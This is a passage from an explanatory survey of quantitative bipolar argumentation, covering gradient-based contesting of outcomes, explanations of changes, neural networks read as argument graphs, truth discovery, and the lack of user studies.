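Suppose x is 0.8, which gives a a strength of 0.44, and the target is 0.55. The gradient is +0.2, so the search raises x until it reaches 1, where the strength of a is only 0.5. The target is reached at x = 0.09, but lowering x from 0.8 would first weaken a. Restarting the search from a low value of x solves the problem. The search can get stuck this way only if there are several paths from e to a, because an argument's effect never changes direction along a single path.

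### Explaining a change that has already happened

*Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón, 2025) covers the case where an outcome has already changed and someone wants to know why. The method compares the graphs before and after an update and looks for the changes that altered the order of two arguments. It doesn't use gradients or propose further changes.

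In their example, an agent first prefers selling a commodity, with a strength of 4, to buying it, with 2. An update then raises the base score of an existing argument a and adds two arguments, d and e. Afterwards buying still has 2, but selling has 0. The paper distinguishes three kinds of explanation:

- A sufficient explanation is a set of changes that disturbs the old order without the others. Adding e alone does this, and so does the change to a, which produces a tie.
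- A counterfactual explanation is a sufficient one whose reversal restores the old order while the other changes remain. Only e qualifies on its own, because reversing the change to a leaves a tie.
- A necessary explanation is a smallest set of which at least one member must change to disturb the order. Here it consists of a and e.

The counterfactual explanation is the most useful of these for someone contesting the decision to buy, because refuting e would restore the decision to sell even if the rest of the update stands.

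### Neural networks as argument graphs

Potyka (2020), in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*, shows that a multilayer perceptron with logistic units is itself an argument graph. Its units are the arguments, connections with positive weights are supports, and connections with negative weights are attacks. An argument with base score t has the strength

σ = logistic(ln(t/(1 − t)) + Σ wᵢσᵢ),

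where the sum runs over its attackers and supporters. This is the usual formula for a logistic unit with bias θ = ln(t/(1 − t)). A bias of 0 corresponds to a base score of 0.5, and a bias of −4.6 to a base score of 0.01.

The chain rule relates the gradients for the base score and the bias. Since θ = ln t − ln(1 − t), its derivative is

dθ/dt = 1/t + 1/(1 − t) = 1/(t(1 − t)),

and therefore

∂σ/∂t = (∂σ/∂θ) / (t(1 − t)).

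The earlier example p = logistic(2a − b) has a bias of 0, so its output is an argument with a base score of 0.5, supported by a with weight 2 and attacked by b with weight −1. At (1, 1), the gradient of p with respect to the bias is p(1 − p) = 0.197, and the gradient with respect to the base score is 0.197/0.25 = 0.786.

For input features between 0 and 1, the argument graph adds nothing to ordinary attribution. An input has no attackers or supporters, so its base score is its value and its gradient score is the ordinary gradient, which here is 0.393 for a and −0.197 for b. For other units, the score is the gradient with respect to the bias, on a different scale.

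The change of scale can alter a ranking. If two units have the same bias gradient of 0.02 but base scores of 0.5 and 0.01, their argument scores are 0.08 and 2.02. The second unit looks 25 times as influential only because a small step in a base score near 0 corresponds to a large step in the bias.

The argument view lets a person state a unit's bias as an initial degree of belief, and build a small graph by hand and then train it on data. Potyka considers building graphs this way more promising than using them to read trained networks, which "remain difficult to understand due to their size and density". The logistic rule is also smooth, so its derivatives exist even at ties, where DF-QuAD's are missing.

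Yin and colleagues suggest using link scores to debug neural networks. Their layered test graphs had random weights with absolute values of at most 1, but trained networks can have larger weights. They also didn't check how correcting one output affects the outputs for other inputs.

### Truth discovery

In a 2024 workshop paper, Yin, Potyka and Toni applied scores for arguments and links to truth discovery, which means judging which sources to trust and which of their claims are true. A trustworthy source makes its claims more credible, and credible claims make the source more trustworthy, so the argument graphs contain cycles.

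Link scores can be useful here, for example when a source and a claim support each other. If both have base scores of 0.5, DF-QuAD raises their strengths to 0.75, then 0.875, and eventually to 1. Both strengths also reach 1 from any other base scores above 0, so the claim's gradient score for the source is zero. Yet without the claim, the source's strength would be only 0.5. The link from the claim to the source has a gradient score of 0.67, which reflects this dependence. Under Potyka's logistic rule with weights of 1, both strengths settle at 0.66, and the claim's own gradient score is 0.21.

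### Tests with people

The experiments on contesting and changing outcomes used computer-generated graphs and no human participants. *Explaining Arguments' Strength* and *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* both leave user studies to future work. Such a study could give people a decision they disagree with and test whether link scores help them find an effective objection more often than changing a few numbers and recomputing the result does.
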